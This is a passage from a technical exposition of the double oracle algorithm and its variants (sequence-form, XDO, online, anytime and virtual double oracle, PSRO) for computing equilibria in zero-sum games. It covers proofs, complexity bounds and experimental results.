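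If the defender had to stop after the second round and used its latest mixture, its worst case would be −2, which is worse than the −1 of the policy it started with. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) fixes this with a version of the algorithm that keeps the highest lower bound $\ell$ and the lowest upper bound $u$ found so far, and returns the mixtures that achieved them. These mixtures may come from different rounds, because $\ell$ depends only on the defender's mixture and $u$ only on the attacker's.

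### Why it stops, and why the answer is right

Suppose that in some round both oracles return policies that are already in the restricted game. The mixtures $x$ and $y$ are an equilibrium of that game, so no policy in $D$ earns more than $w$ against $y$, and no policy in $K$ holds $x$ below $w$. Hence $u \le w$ and $\ell \ge w$. Since $\ell \le v \le u$ always holds,

$$w \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; v \;\le\; u \;\le\; w ,$$

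so all of these numbers are equal and the gap is zero.

So whenever the gap is above zero, at least one of the two responses is new. If the full game has $n$ defender policies and $m$ attacker policies and the algorithm starts with one of each, it adds policies in at most $n + m - 2$ rounds. In the example that limit is 6, and the algorithm needed 2. The limit is too large to be useful when $n$ has thousands of digits, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the number of rounds can be exponential for some games with many steps.

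It remains to show that a zero gap means equilibrium. For any defender mixture $x'$ and any attacker mixture $y'$,

$$x'^\top A y \;\le\; u \;=\; \ell \;\le\; x^\top A y' .$$

Setting $x' = x$ on the left and $y' = y$ on the right shows that $x^\top A y$ equals both bounds. So the defender cannot gain by switching from $x$, and the attacker cannot gain by switching from $y$. If the algorithm stops earlier, the gap between the bounds is still an upper bound on the defender's exploitability.

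This proof holds for any starting policies, so a bad choice can waste rounds but cannot produce a false certificate. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to solve many similar games quickly. It trains a model on games that have already been solved, uses the model to propose 50 starting policies for each player in a new game, and then runs the exact algorithm. In the largest test, the defender inspects 3 of 40 sites and the attacker attacks 3, which gives each side 9,880 choices. With at most three rounds of additions, the learned start brought the gap under the tolerance in 90.7 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 52.7 per cent for a hand-written rule.

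On a smaller version with 16 sites, Wang and colleagues also tried checking only the attacker's response. This check had false-acceptance rates of 36 per cent with one proposal model and 9 per cent with another. It establishes the worst case for the defender's mixture, but a much better mixture may exist outside the restricted game, and only the defender's oracle would find it. Wang and colleagues also prove that changing each payoff in the matrix by at most $\delta$ changes the gap of a fixed pair of mixtures by at most $2\delta$, so small payoff errors affect the certificate only slightly.

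### The single-oracle version and Benders' decomposition

McMahan and colleagues developed the algorithm from a simpler one that uses an oracle only for the defender and lists every attacker policy. The simpler algorithm applies Benders' decomposition, a 1962 method for linear programs that become easy once some variables are fixed. Here, fixing the attacker's mixture $y$ leaves the defender with an ordinary planning problem.

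Let $V(y) = \max_i (Ay)_i$ be the most the defender can earn against $y$. The attacker wants the $y$ that makes $V$ smallest. Each defender policy has a payoff that is a linear function of $y$, and $V$ is the maximum of these functions at each $y$. There are far too many policies to list, so the single-oracle algorithm uses only the functions for the policies found so far. It solves a linear program to find the $y$ that minimises the maximum of those functions. The oracle then returns the policy whose function is highest at that $y$ among all defender policies, and the algorithm adds this policy to its set.

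Leaving functions out can lower the maximum but never raise it, so the linear program's answer is a lower bound on the game value, and this bound never falls as the algorithm adds functions. In the four-by-four game, starting from d1, the single-oracle algorithm finds d3 and then d2. Its lower bounds are −1, −1/2 and 0, and its upper bounds are 1, 1/2 and 0, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0. McMahan notes that the method is both the dual of Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition and a special case of Kelley's cutting-plane method, which builds up a curved function from straight pieces in the same way.

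The drawback is that this algorithm needs a full list of attacks. If an adversary may put two sensors in any of 100 locations, there are 4,950 placements, and each needs a table with a cost for every cell and direction of movement. The double oracle algorithm replaces the list with a second oracle, but it loses the steadily improving bound, because $w$ no longer bounds the game value once both players are restricted.

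### The robot experiments

McMahan and colleagues tested both versions on a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, where overturned tables and boxes served as obstacles for games of robot laser tag. Each cell the robot crossed added about 1 to its penalty. Being seen added another 20 next to a sensor, falling to 10 at the edge of the sensor's range. The robot's oracle was Dijkstra's algorithm, and the adversary's was a deliberately crude search that compared every possible sensor placement.

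The alternative was to solve the whole game as one linear program with commercial software. Because the costs along a path add up, the program could be written in a compact form that grows with the number of cells and directions. It didn't need a variable for each of the robot's policies, which would have been too many to solve for. The table gives average times over five runs on a 1 GHz computer.

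| Problem | Grid | Sensor placements | Direct linear program (s) | Double oracle (s) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 | 10.2 | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 | 17 |
| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 | 15 |

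On problem E, the double oracle algorithm was 476 times as fast as the linear programming software. That ratio overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the software was running short of memory on problems C, D and E. The algorithm was 30 times as fast on A and 12 times as fast on B, which is probably a fairer measure. The answers were practically exact, because McMahan reports that the algorithms ran until the gap was below 0.005.

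Part of the saving comes from Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds a shortest path much faster than general software solves a linear program of the same size. This helps the single-oracle version just as much. The double oracle version was faster still on every problem, most clearly on those with many sensor placements. McMahan and colleagues attribute this to small supports, a mixture's support being the set of policies to which it gives a positive probability. In one solution, 4 sensor placements carried 99 per cent of the adversary's probability. The algorithm adds at most one placement per round and ran for 47 rounds on problem B, so it handled no more than 48 of the 328 placements. Ignoring the rest saves a lot of memory. On the largest grid, a single placement's cost table has 972,704 entries, and 32 such tables filled almost half of the computer's 512 megabytes.

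Small supports are common in other games too. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 games with between 56 and 1,933 strategies per player. No equilibrium they found used more than 27 strategies, and in seven of the games a single strategy was enough. The equilibrium for Connect Four used 23 of 1,470 strategies. But in symmetric games with random payoffs, the expected support is about half of all strategies, so the double oracle algorithm ends up building most of the matrix.

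The speed also depends on the assumption that the robot cannot observe the costs. Let $c_j(e)$ be the cost of step $e$ under sensor placement $j$. If the robot learns nothing about the placement on the way, the expected cost of a path is

$$\sum_j y_j \sum_{e} c_j(e) \;=\; \sum_{e} \Big( \sum_j y_j \, c_j(e) \Big),$$

which is its cost on a single map that averages all the placements. One run of Dijkstra's algorithm on this average map gives an exact best response to the whole mixture. If the robot could notice that a sensor was watching it, the first few steps would tell it something about the placement, and the best way to continue would depend on what it had noticed. No average map captures that. The assumption still holds if the robot can detect sensors only when it is too late, for instance because being seen ends the game.

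McMahan and colleagues also assume that the robot knows the map, the effects of its movements and the finite list of possible sensor placements, and that both players choose their policies at the outset. But the proof holds for any finite payoff matrix, as long as both exact oracles are available.

### Best responses that are nearly optimal

Many oracles return a response that is close to the best without being the best. Dinh and colleagues prove that if every response is within $\epsilon$ of optimal, the algorithm still ends at an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. The argument resembles the exact one. Since there are finitely many policies, both oracles eventually return policies that are already in the restricted game. The defender's returned policy earns at most $w$ against $y$, and the true best response earns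 at most $\epsilon$ more. With the same reasoning for the attacker,

$$u \le w + \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell \ge w - \epsilon .$$

The errors of the two players add up, so the defender's exploitability can reach $2\epsilon$. The following game shows this with $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| d2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The algorithm starts with d1 and a1. The best response to a1 is d2, but d1's payoff against a1 is within 0.1 of d2's, so the defender's oracle may return d1. The attacker's oracle may return a1 for the same reason. If both do, neither has found anything new, so the measured gap is 0 and the algorithm stops with d1, whose worst-case payoff is −0.1. Always playing d2 would guarantee 0.1, so the exploitability is 0.2.

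Anyone who knows $\epsilon$ can account for it by adding $2\epsilon$ to the measured gap. Only the two responses in the final round matter, because a poor response in an earlier round slows the algorithm but doesn't affect the final check. The lemma doesn't provide $\epsilon$, so someone has to establish it separately. Some optimisation software reports how far its answer could be from the optimum, but a reinforcement learning run usually doesn't. Without such a bound, the algorithm can stop at a highly exploitable mixture with a measured gap of zero.

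### Continuous strategy sets

If the attacker can choose any perturbation within a budget, it has infinitely many policies, so the proof that the algorithm stops no longer works. In *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) prove a replacement result for games in which each strategy is a vector of real numbers. The algorithm's steps stay the same. Each restricted game is still finite, so linear programming can solve it, while the oracles search the infinite strategy sets.

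The theorem has three conditions. Each player's strategy set must be compact, meaning here that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. The payoff must be a continuous function of the two strategies, so tiny changes in a strategy cause only tiny changes in the payoff. The oracles must return responses that are optimal over the entire strategy set. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that the first two conditions also ensure that the game has an equilibrium and a value.

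Under these conditions, with any tolerance $\epsilon$ above zero, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds and returns an $\epsilon$-equilibrium in which each player mixes over finitely many strategies. With a tolerance of zero, it may run forever, in which case the gap tends to zero, though it may rise in some rounds. Some subsequence of the mixtures then converges, and the limit of every convergent subsequence is an equilibrium. Convergence here means that the expected value of any continuous function approaches its expected value under the limit mixture.

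The full sequence of mixtures may fail to converge. Adam and colleagues construct an example by giving one player two copies of every strategy, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The oracle may then alternate between the copies forever, which is harmless for the payoffs. Kroupa and Votroubek (2021) extend the theorem to more than two players in *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games*, and they never saw the sequence fail to converge in their test games.

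To see why the gap must shrink, suppose that a new best response lies very close to a strategy already in the restricted game. By continuity, it earns almost the same as that strategy, which earns no more than $w$. So a response that beats $w$ by a clear margin must lie some minimum distance from all the earlier ones, and a compact set has room for only finitely many points that far apart. The resulting bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is useless for an image with thousands of pixels. Adam and colleagues leave the actual speed of convergence as an open problem.

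One of their test games is simple enough to check by hand. Both players choose a number between −1 and 1, and the payoff to the first player, here the defender, is

$$5xy - 2x^2 - 2xy^2 - y .$$

In equilibrium, the defender always plays $x = 0.2$, and the attacker uses only two of its infinitely many strategies, playing 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. When the defender plays $x = 0.2$, the payoff is $-0.08 - 0.4y^2$, which is never below −0.48. Against the attacker's mixture, the average payoff is $0.8x - 2x^2 - 0.56$, which is never above −0.48. The two bounds agree, so the value of the game is −0.48.

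Global optimality is the hardest condition to meet. For their one-dimensional games, Adam and colleagues took the best point on an evenly spaced grid, which is optimal only up to the grid's spacing. Kroupa and Votroubek used methods with a global guarantee for polynomial payoffs. For some other games they used a local solver, which can stop at a response that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. They report that the local solver worked well enough, but the theorem does not cover those runs.

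The continuity requirement also excludes some natural games. In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields, and in the standard version the larger force wins a battlefield however small its advantage. Adam and colleagues had to replace this jump in the payoff with a steep slope before their theorem applied. A classifier's error jumps in the same way, from 0 to 1, when a perturbation pushes an image across the boundary between two classes. The theorem can therefore cover a game that uses a continuous loss, but not one that counts errors.

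## How many iterations it can take, and variants that need fewer

The double oracle algorithm always stops on a finite game, but it may have to add every policy first. If each player has $2^{20}$ policies, it could take about a million rounds, with two best responses computed in each. Zhang and Sandholm constructed games where this happens, even though the games are easy to describe and one has an obvious solution.

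### Games that take exponentially many rounds

In guess-the-string, the defender picks a string of $k$ bits, one bit at a time, while the attacker tries to guess it. The defender scores −1 if the guess is right and 1 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random among all $2^k$ strings (1,048,576 for $k = 20$). Double oracle adds at most one policy per player in each round, so it needs on the order of $2^k$ rounds to find this equilibrium, however it starts or breaks ties.

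An approximate answer takes far fewer rounds. After about $2t$ rounds, both players have the same $t$ strings. A defender who chooses evenly among them has a worst-case payoff of $1 - 2/t$, and the game value is just below 1, so the exploitability is less than $2/t$. With 100 strings it is under 0.02, whatever $k$ is. The number of rounds needed to bring exploitability below $\epsilon$ therefore grows only like $1/\epsilon$.

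The bigger-number game has no such shortcut. Each player chooses a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly 1, and they draw if the numbers are equal. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose $n-1$, with no mixing.

Suppose both players start with 0. The best reply is 1, because it wins 2 points and any higher number wins only 1. Both players add 1 to their policies and play it in the next restricted game. The best reply to 1 is 2, and in general to $m$ it is $m+1$, so the algorithm moves up one number per round. With $n = 2^{20}$, it adds policies for 1,048,575 rounds. If the starting numbers are random, the higher one is on average about two thirds of the way up, which leaves about 350,000 rounds.

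Accepting an approximate equilibrium saves no rounds here. While both players choose some $m$ below the maximum, each could gain 2 points by switching to $m+1$. The gap therefore stays at 4 for a million rounds and then drops to 0.

The game needs only on the order of $k$ states when $n = 2^k$. The players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. Scoring the result only requires tracking whether the numbers are equal so far, could still end up exactly 1 apart, or are certain to differ by more, which takes a few states per digit.

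### Ties, and what happens in practice

In the bigger-number game, the restricted equilibrium and the best responses are unique in every round, so the result does not depend on how the software breaks ties. Two other results by Zhang and Sandholm for zero-sum games do depend on tie-breaking.

In one version of the bigger-number game, the winner always scores 1, so every higher number is an equally good reply. The algorithm takes on the order of $2^k$ rounds if the oracle always returns the lowest of these replies, but if the oracle picks one at random, the algorithm reaches the highest number in roughly 14 rounds for $k = 20$.

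In the other game, chance selects one of $k$ situations, and each player then makes a single choice between 0 and 1. In one situation the defender wins by matching the attacker, and in the rest it wins by choosing 1, whatever the attacker does. The algorithm can take at least $2^{k-1}$ rounds to bring the gap below $2/k$, but only if the starting policies, the restricted equilibria and the best responses are all chosen as badly as the algorithm allows. Adding a response only when it improves the payoff by some minimum amount rules out this bad run, because many of the attacker's additions don't improve its payoff. The same rule doesn't help in the bigger-number game, where every addition gains 2 points.

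This last game is the only zero-sum example that stays small when written as a tree, with a separate node for every history of play. The tree for the 20-digit bigger-number game has more than a million nodes, so a million rounds is not exponential in the tree's size. It is an open question whether the algorithm can take exponentially many rounds on a zero-sum game tree without such unlucky choices.

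In practice, double oracle takes far fewer rounds than in these examples. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate, such as a version of the board game Stratego. Strong play is a weaker standard than low exploitability, which is hard to measure in games of that size. But McMahan and colleagues' robot experiments, which used exact oracles, also needed only 14 to 47 rounds.

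### A limit for every method that uses best responses

A better algorithm could find an equilibrium faster with the same oracles, but only to a limited extent. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) considers games with $N$ policies per player, payoffs between 0 and 1, and oracles that return an exact best response in one unit of time. It proves that any algorithm needs at least about $\sqrt{N}$ units of time, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reliably get within 1/4 of the equilibrium payoff in every such game. It also gives an algorithm that finds an $\epsilon$-equilibrium in about $\sqrt{N}/\epsilon^2$ units of time. Without best-response oracles, the time is about $N$.

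For a million policies, the square root is a thousand, which is manageable. For the $16^{2430}$ rules on the robot's map, the square root has more than 1,400 digits. The robot problem is easy anyway because costs add up along a path, and the lower bound is for games without such structure. A guarantee of few rounds therefore has to depend on some property of the game, such as a small equilibrium or a manageable number of decision points.

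### Mixing at every decision point

In a game with many steps, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations a player might face. In an example from *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021), player 1 chooses one of two tables, and both players then play rock-paper-scissors there. Player 2's policy must specify an action for each table, so there are nine possible policies. Three are enough for an equilibrium: rock at both tables, paper at both, and scissors at both, each with probability 1/3. Yet the double oracle algorithm with exact best responses added all nine in 122 of 150 runs. With ten tables, player 2 would have 59,049 policies but only 30 combinations of a table and an action.

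Two variants build the restricted game from such smaller pieces. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) introduced sequence-form double oracle, which uses sequences of one player's actions. In each round, the algorithm solves a linear program over the sequences found so far, searches the full game tree for best responses, and adds the sequences in them.

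When the restricted game is built from sequences of actions instead of whole policies, its solution doesn't specify what to do in situations outside that game. Each player therefore has a default policy for those situations, such as taking the first action on a list. A player may also reach a point in the restricted game where it has no permitted action. The algorithm treats this point as an end of the game and gives it the payoff that would follow if that player used its default policy and the opponent replied perfectly. If this payoff were too favourable to the defender, the attacker's best response could look weaker than it is, and the resulting lower bound on the game value would be false.

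With these payoffs, Bošanský and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends at an exact equilibrium. Each round before the last adds at least one sequence, and the number of sequences is at most proportional to the size of the game tree. They compared the algorithm with solving the whole game as one linear program. The table shows the version that was usually fastest, which looks for a best response in each round only for the player whose bound is further from the value of the restricted game.

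| Game | Whole linear program | Sequence-form double oracle | Rounds | Sequences used by each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border patrol | 352 s | 21 s | 209 | 13.2% and 0.25% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | out of memory | 4.9 hours | 591 | 0.65% and 0.20% |
| Simplified poker | 278 s | 183 s | 267 | 1.75% and 1.76% |

In phantom tic-tac-toe the players cannot see each other's marks, which gives a game tree of about a billion nodes. Trying sensible moves first, both in the default policy and in the search, cut the time to about two hours. On smaller poker games, the single linear program was often faster than double oracle. Bošanský and colleagues suspect that double oracle suits long games better than short ones with many actions, because one best response in a long game adds several useful actions at once. They found that an equilibrium with small support does not guarantee a fast run.

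Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) builds its restricted game from single actions. A decision point is everything a player has observed and done so far. At each decision point, the player may mix among the actions that at least one policy in the population takes there. If one policy plays rock at both tables and another plays paper at both, the restricted game also allows rock at one table and paper at the other. The resulting policy randomises at every step. The guarantee applies directly to this policy because XDO computes its probabilities for step-by-step play. Averaging the policies of an ordinary mixture into one that randomises at every step would lose the guarantee.

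In every round of XDO except the last, at least one player gains an action at some decision point, so the number of rounds is at most the number of decision points, counting the ends of the game. McAleer and colleagues also study games in which chance selects one of $k$ matching games with $n$ actions each. XDO needs $2n$ rounds for any $k$. For $k = 10$ and $n = 3$ that is 6 rounds, while the best known upper bound for the ordinary double oracle algorithm is $2 \times 3^{10} = 118{,}098$.

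This comparison is between guarantees, and the ordinary algorithm may need far fewer rounds than its guarantee allows. McAleer and colleagues prove a lower bound for it of only $k(n-1)+1$ rounds, or 21 here, on a slightly altered version of these games. XDO's guarantee is also weak for the bigger-number game. A decision point includes the player's own earlier digits, so 20 digits give each player more than a million decision points.

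In Leduc poker, a small two-round benchmark game, XDO reduced the gap to 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the iterations that the ordinary algorithm needed. The ordinary algorithm had a larger gap after 150 iterations than XDO had after 7. But XDO's iterations take more computation, because a few policies can combine into a large restricted game. If the equilibrium uses most actions, XDO ends up solving the whole game, which would have been quicker to do from the start.

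### Learning the mixture gradually

When the restricted game is too large for linear programming, the players can learn their mixtures by playing it repeatedly. In the multiplicative weights method, each policy has a weight, and the player chooses policies in proportion to their weights. After the opponent plays mixture $y^t$, the defender updates

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i \, \exp\!\big(\eta \, (A y^t)_i\big),$$

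where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Policies that would have done well against $y^t$ gain weight.

Here a player's regret is how much more it would have earned per update with the best single policy in hindsight. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the players' average mixtures over $T$ updates, and let $a$ be the defender's average payoff. The defender's regret is $\max_i (A\bar{y})_i - a$ and the attacker's is $a - \min_j (\bar{x}^\top A)_j$. Adding them gives

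$$\text{defender's regret} + \text{attacker's regret} \;=\; \max_i (A\bar{y})_i - \min_j (\bar{x}^\top A)_j ,$$

which is the gap of the average mixtures. If both regrets tend to zero, the averages approach an equilibrium.

In online double oracle, the method that Dinh and colleagues propose, each player runs multiplicative weights over only the policies it has discovered. After every update, an oracle computes the best response to the opponent's average play since the last discovery. If this response is new, the player adds it and resets all weights to be equal. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

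$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln k}{2T}},$$

where $k$ is the number of policies discovered. The total number of policies, $n$, does not appear.

Multiplicative weights over all $n$ policies has a bound of $\sqrt{\ln n / 2T}$, which can be smaller than online double oracle's. With $n = 1{,}933$ and $k = 27$, $\ln n$ is about 8 and $k \ln k$ is about 89, so online double oracle needs about 12 times as many updates for the same guarantee, though each update involves far fewer policies. Online double oracle has the better bound when $n$ is extremely large and $k$ stays small. Nobody has a useful general limit on $k$, and Dinh and colleagues note that it equals $n$ in the worst case.

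In experiments, online double oracle beat the ordinary algorithm on almost all of 15 games. However, the ordinary algorithm had to solve each restricted game by multiplicative weights, with every update counted, which puts it at a disadvantage whenever a linear program could solve the restricted game at once. A clearer advantage is that an online learner can exploit a weak opponent. Against a poker opponent limited to 20 policies, online double oracle soon earned a positive payoff, while an equilibrium player's payoff stayed almost constant.

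How often to call the oracle is a separate choice. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) sets this with a parameter $m(j)$, the number of learning updates between oracle calls in the $j$-th restricted game. The updates use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method from computer poker that tracks regret separately at each decision point. Setting $m(j) = 1$ gives a version of online double oracle for games with many steps.

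XDO also fits this framework, and the analysis shows that it can need a lot of computation despite taking few rounds. In the version that Tang and colleagues analyse, XDO halves its tolerance each time it expands the restricted game. The error of CFR is guaranteed to fall only like one over the square root of the number of updates, so halving it takes four times as many. The number of updates required for the guarantee therefore grows like $4^j$, where $j$ is the number of expansions, which is a factor of about a million after ten expansions. Since there can be as many expansions as decision points, the total work can be exponential in the number of decision points, even though the number of rounds is linear.

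Their remedy, periodic double oracle, calls the oracle after a fixed number of updates, such as 50, which makes the total work polynomial in the number of decision points. Periodic double oracle converged faster than XDO in every game where they compared the two, and in Leduc poker it slightly outperformed a strong version of CFR late in the run. The best interval varied, and the theory gives no rule for choosing it. In the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, long intervals slowed early progress but gave the lowest final exploitability.

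### Keeping exploitability from rising

The ordinary algorithm can return a worse mixture after an extra round, because it optimises against only the opponent policies found so far. In their work on anytime PSRO, McAleer and colleagues tested a nine-action game in which exploitability rises in every round except the last.

Anytime PSRO gives each player a separate restricted game. The defender may mix only over its discovered policies $D$, but the attacker may use any policy in the full game. The defender's mixture then attains

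$$\max_{x \text{ over } D} \; \min_j \; (x^\top A)_j ,$$

which is the best true worst case available from $D$. Adding a policy to $D$ enlarges the set of mixtures in the maximum, so this number can never fall. The same holds for the attacker with the roles reversed.

In the four-by-four game whose gap rose from 2 to 4, the defender has policies d1 and d2 after one round of additions, with payoffs of (0, −1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −2, 1) against the four attacks. The defender's worst case at this point is −2 under the ordinary algorithm, or −1 if the algorithm keeps its best mixture so far. The anytime mixture plays d1 with probability 2/5 and d2 with probability 3/5, and its worst case is −2/5.

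However, each round becomes harder to solve. A linear program still works if the list of attacks is short. Otherwise, the algorithm has to keep updating an attacker's best response while it adjusts the defender's mixture. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that the guarantee holds only up to approximation error when the responses are trained.

Anytime PSRO's worst-case payoff never falls, but it may not improve for many rounds. In the bigger-number game, every mixture over the numbers up to $m$ loses at least 1 point to $m+1$. The best reply to such a mixture is never higher than $m+1$, so the highest number anytime PSRO has found also rises by at most one per round. The same argument applies to online double oracle.

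### Giving new policies a history

When online double oracle discovers a policy, it resets all the weights and discards what it has learned about the old ones. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, instead give the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been present from the start. This takes only one payoff calculation, because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture. Over $\tau$ updates, the total payoff of policy $i$ is

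$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} (A y^t)_i \;=\; \tau \, (A \bar{y})_i ,$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the opponent's average mixture so far. The new weight is therefore $\exp(\eta \tau (A\bar{y})_i)$, and the old policies keep theirs. Suppose two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and a new one enters with weight 3. The player then uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would give each of them 1/3 and lose the two-to-one preference between the old ones.

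Each time a policy is added, the regret bound grows by the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight after the addition to the total before it. In the example this is $\ln(6/3) = \ln 2$. If these terms and the logarithm of the initial number of policies sum to at most a constant times $k$ for each player, and the learning rate is set accordingly, the gap shrinks like $\sqrt{k/T}$. Online double oracle's rate is $\sqrt{k \ln k / T}$, so with 130 policies the new rate is better by a factor of about 2.2, ignoring constants. The new rate covers only deviations to policies already discovered, so an undiscovered attack can still make the full gap larger.

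The condition on the costs is an assumption, but Wang and colleagues checked it experimentally. The largest cost per policy was about 0.7 in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and 1.0 in Leduc poker. In random matrix games, it rose from 2.8 with 25 policies per player to almost 4.0 with 250. These values are moderate, but the rise suggests the condition may not hold in much larger games.

The exponent grows with $\tau$, so a long history can also make the weights too extreme, and nearly all the probability may go to whichever policy has done best so far. The discounted version divides the exponent by a number $\beta$ when it recomputes the weights. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives virtual double oracle, and an infinite $\beta$ gives the uniform reset. The table shows results after 200 exact best-response calls per player, measured as half the gap divided by the largest payoff in the game. Wang and colleagues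 chose each discount after seeing the results.

| Game | Uniform reset | Virtual | Discounted virtual | Ordinary double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Goofspiel (4 cards) | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| Liar's dice | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

The ordinary double oracle algorithm, with exact solutions of the restricted games, did best on all six games tested. Virtual double oracle is therefore useful mainly when exact solutions are unavailable.

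In that setting the responses are often imperfect too, and the undiscounted version handles them badly, probably because using the full history gives too much weight to early, poor responses. When the oracle replaced 10 per cent of its actions with random ones, undiscounted virtual double oracle scored 0.031 on Leduc poker (lower is better), compared with 0.022 for the uniform reset. A discount of 50 lowered virtual double oracle's score to 0.017. The theory does not determine how large the discount should be, so users have to find it by experiment.

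### Which variant suits which game

| Situation | Variant | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small equilibrium, exact oracles, restricted games small enough to solve | Ordinary double oracle | Exact equilibrium in finitely many rounds | Rounds can be exponential in the game's description |
| Long game with a searchable tree and few useful sequences | Sequence-form double oracle | Exact equilibrium, with rounds limited by the number of sequences | Every best response searches the full tree |
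| Separate mixing at many decision points, few useful actions at each | XDO | Rounds at most linear in the number of decision points | Large restricted games, and possibly exponential total work |
| As for XDO, but the restricted games are too large to solve accurately each time | Periodic double oracle | Total work polynomial in the number of decision points | The best interval between oracle calls is unknown |
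| Repeated play against an opponent who may be weak | Online double oracle | Regret that depends on the number of discovered policies | That number may be as large as the full set |
| Computation may have to stop early | Anytime PSRO | Exploitability never rises, up to approximation error | A harder problem in every round |
| Mixtures learned gradually while new policies keep arriving | Virtual double oracle, usually discounted | A faster rate over discovered policies, if arrival costs stay low | The discount needs tuning, especially with imperfect responses |

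## Training the best responses with deep reinforcement learning

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy space response oracles (PSRO), the double oracle loop with trained responses. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of PSRO and its variants, lists two other differences from the double oracle algorithm. PSRO estimates payoffs by simulation instead of calculating them, and it may train responses against a mixture that is not an equilibrium.

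### One round of PSRO

Lanctot and colleagues start each player with one policy that acts at random. A round then has five steps:

1. At the start of each training episode, draw an attacker policy from the attacker's current mixture. Train a new defender policy against these draws.
2. Train a new attacker policy in the same way, against draws from the defender's current mixture.
3. Freeze both new policies, so that their weights no longer change.
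4. Play each new policy many times against every policy on the other side, and enter the average payoffs in the table.
5. Solve the enlarged table for two new mixtures, and begin the next round.

Freezing matters because a payoff in the table is correct only for the exact policies that produced it.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) used this loop to decide which security alerts an organisation should investigate. In each period the attacker launches some attacks, ordinary users set off false alarms, and the defender can check only some of the alerts. Both sides see how many alerts of each type are waiting, but only the attacker knows which ones its own attacks caused.

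For each response, Tong and colleagues randomly initialized two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how good they are. They trained the networks for 500 episodes of 400 steps, drawing a new opponent policy for each episode. The loop ended when neither response improved on the current mixture. This took fewer than 15 rounds, although the loop was not guaranteed to end because the players have infinitely many policies.

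Tong and colleagues suggest the defender could draw a new policy in every period, so that the attacker learns nothing from earlier periods. But the worst case computed from the table assumes one draw per game, so it may not hold if the defender switches policies during a game.

### A single-agent problem with a hidden opponent

If two policies train against each other at the same time, each one's task changes whenever the other improves. PSRO instead freezes the opponents and the probability of facing each one while the learner trains, so the learner can treat them as part of its environment. Any method for training a single agent can then train it toward a fixed best response.

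The learner still doesn't know which opponent it is facing. Suppose an episode consists of ten attacks against the defender with two detectors. One attacker policy always uses attack 1, the other always uses attack 2, and the mixture gives each a probability of 1/2. After each attack, the defender finds out which attack was used. Any defender policy without memory has an expected score of 5 out of 10. A policy with memory has to guess only once and can then run the right detector against the other nine attacks, for an expected score of 9.5.

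In general, a learner that observes the attacker's actions and everything the attacker based them on can use Bayes' theorem to update the probability that it faces each opponent. The same calculation turns a mixture of policies into a single policy with memory.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) gives two ways to turn this back into an ordinary single-agent problem. One is to treat the whole history of the episode as the current situation. The other is to replace the mixture of opponents with the equivalent single policy, which Kuhn's theorem justifies. Either way, the learner needs the history to respond optimally. In the example, using a network that receives only the current observation would give a best payoff of 5 for the defender instead of the true 9.5, making the measured gap 4.5 too small.

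Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave their networks a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information from one step to the next. Their network for Leduc poker had two ordinary layers of 128 units followed by an LSTM layer of 32 units. Memory makes a network slower to train, and it doesn't help in games with a single move or games where the opponents' early actions don't reveal how they will act later.

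### Starting weights and training budget

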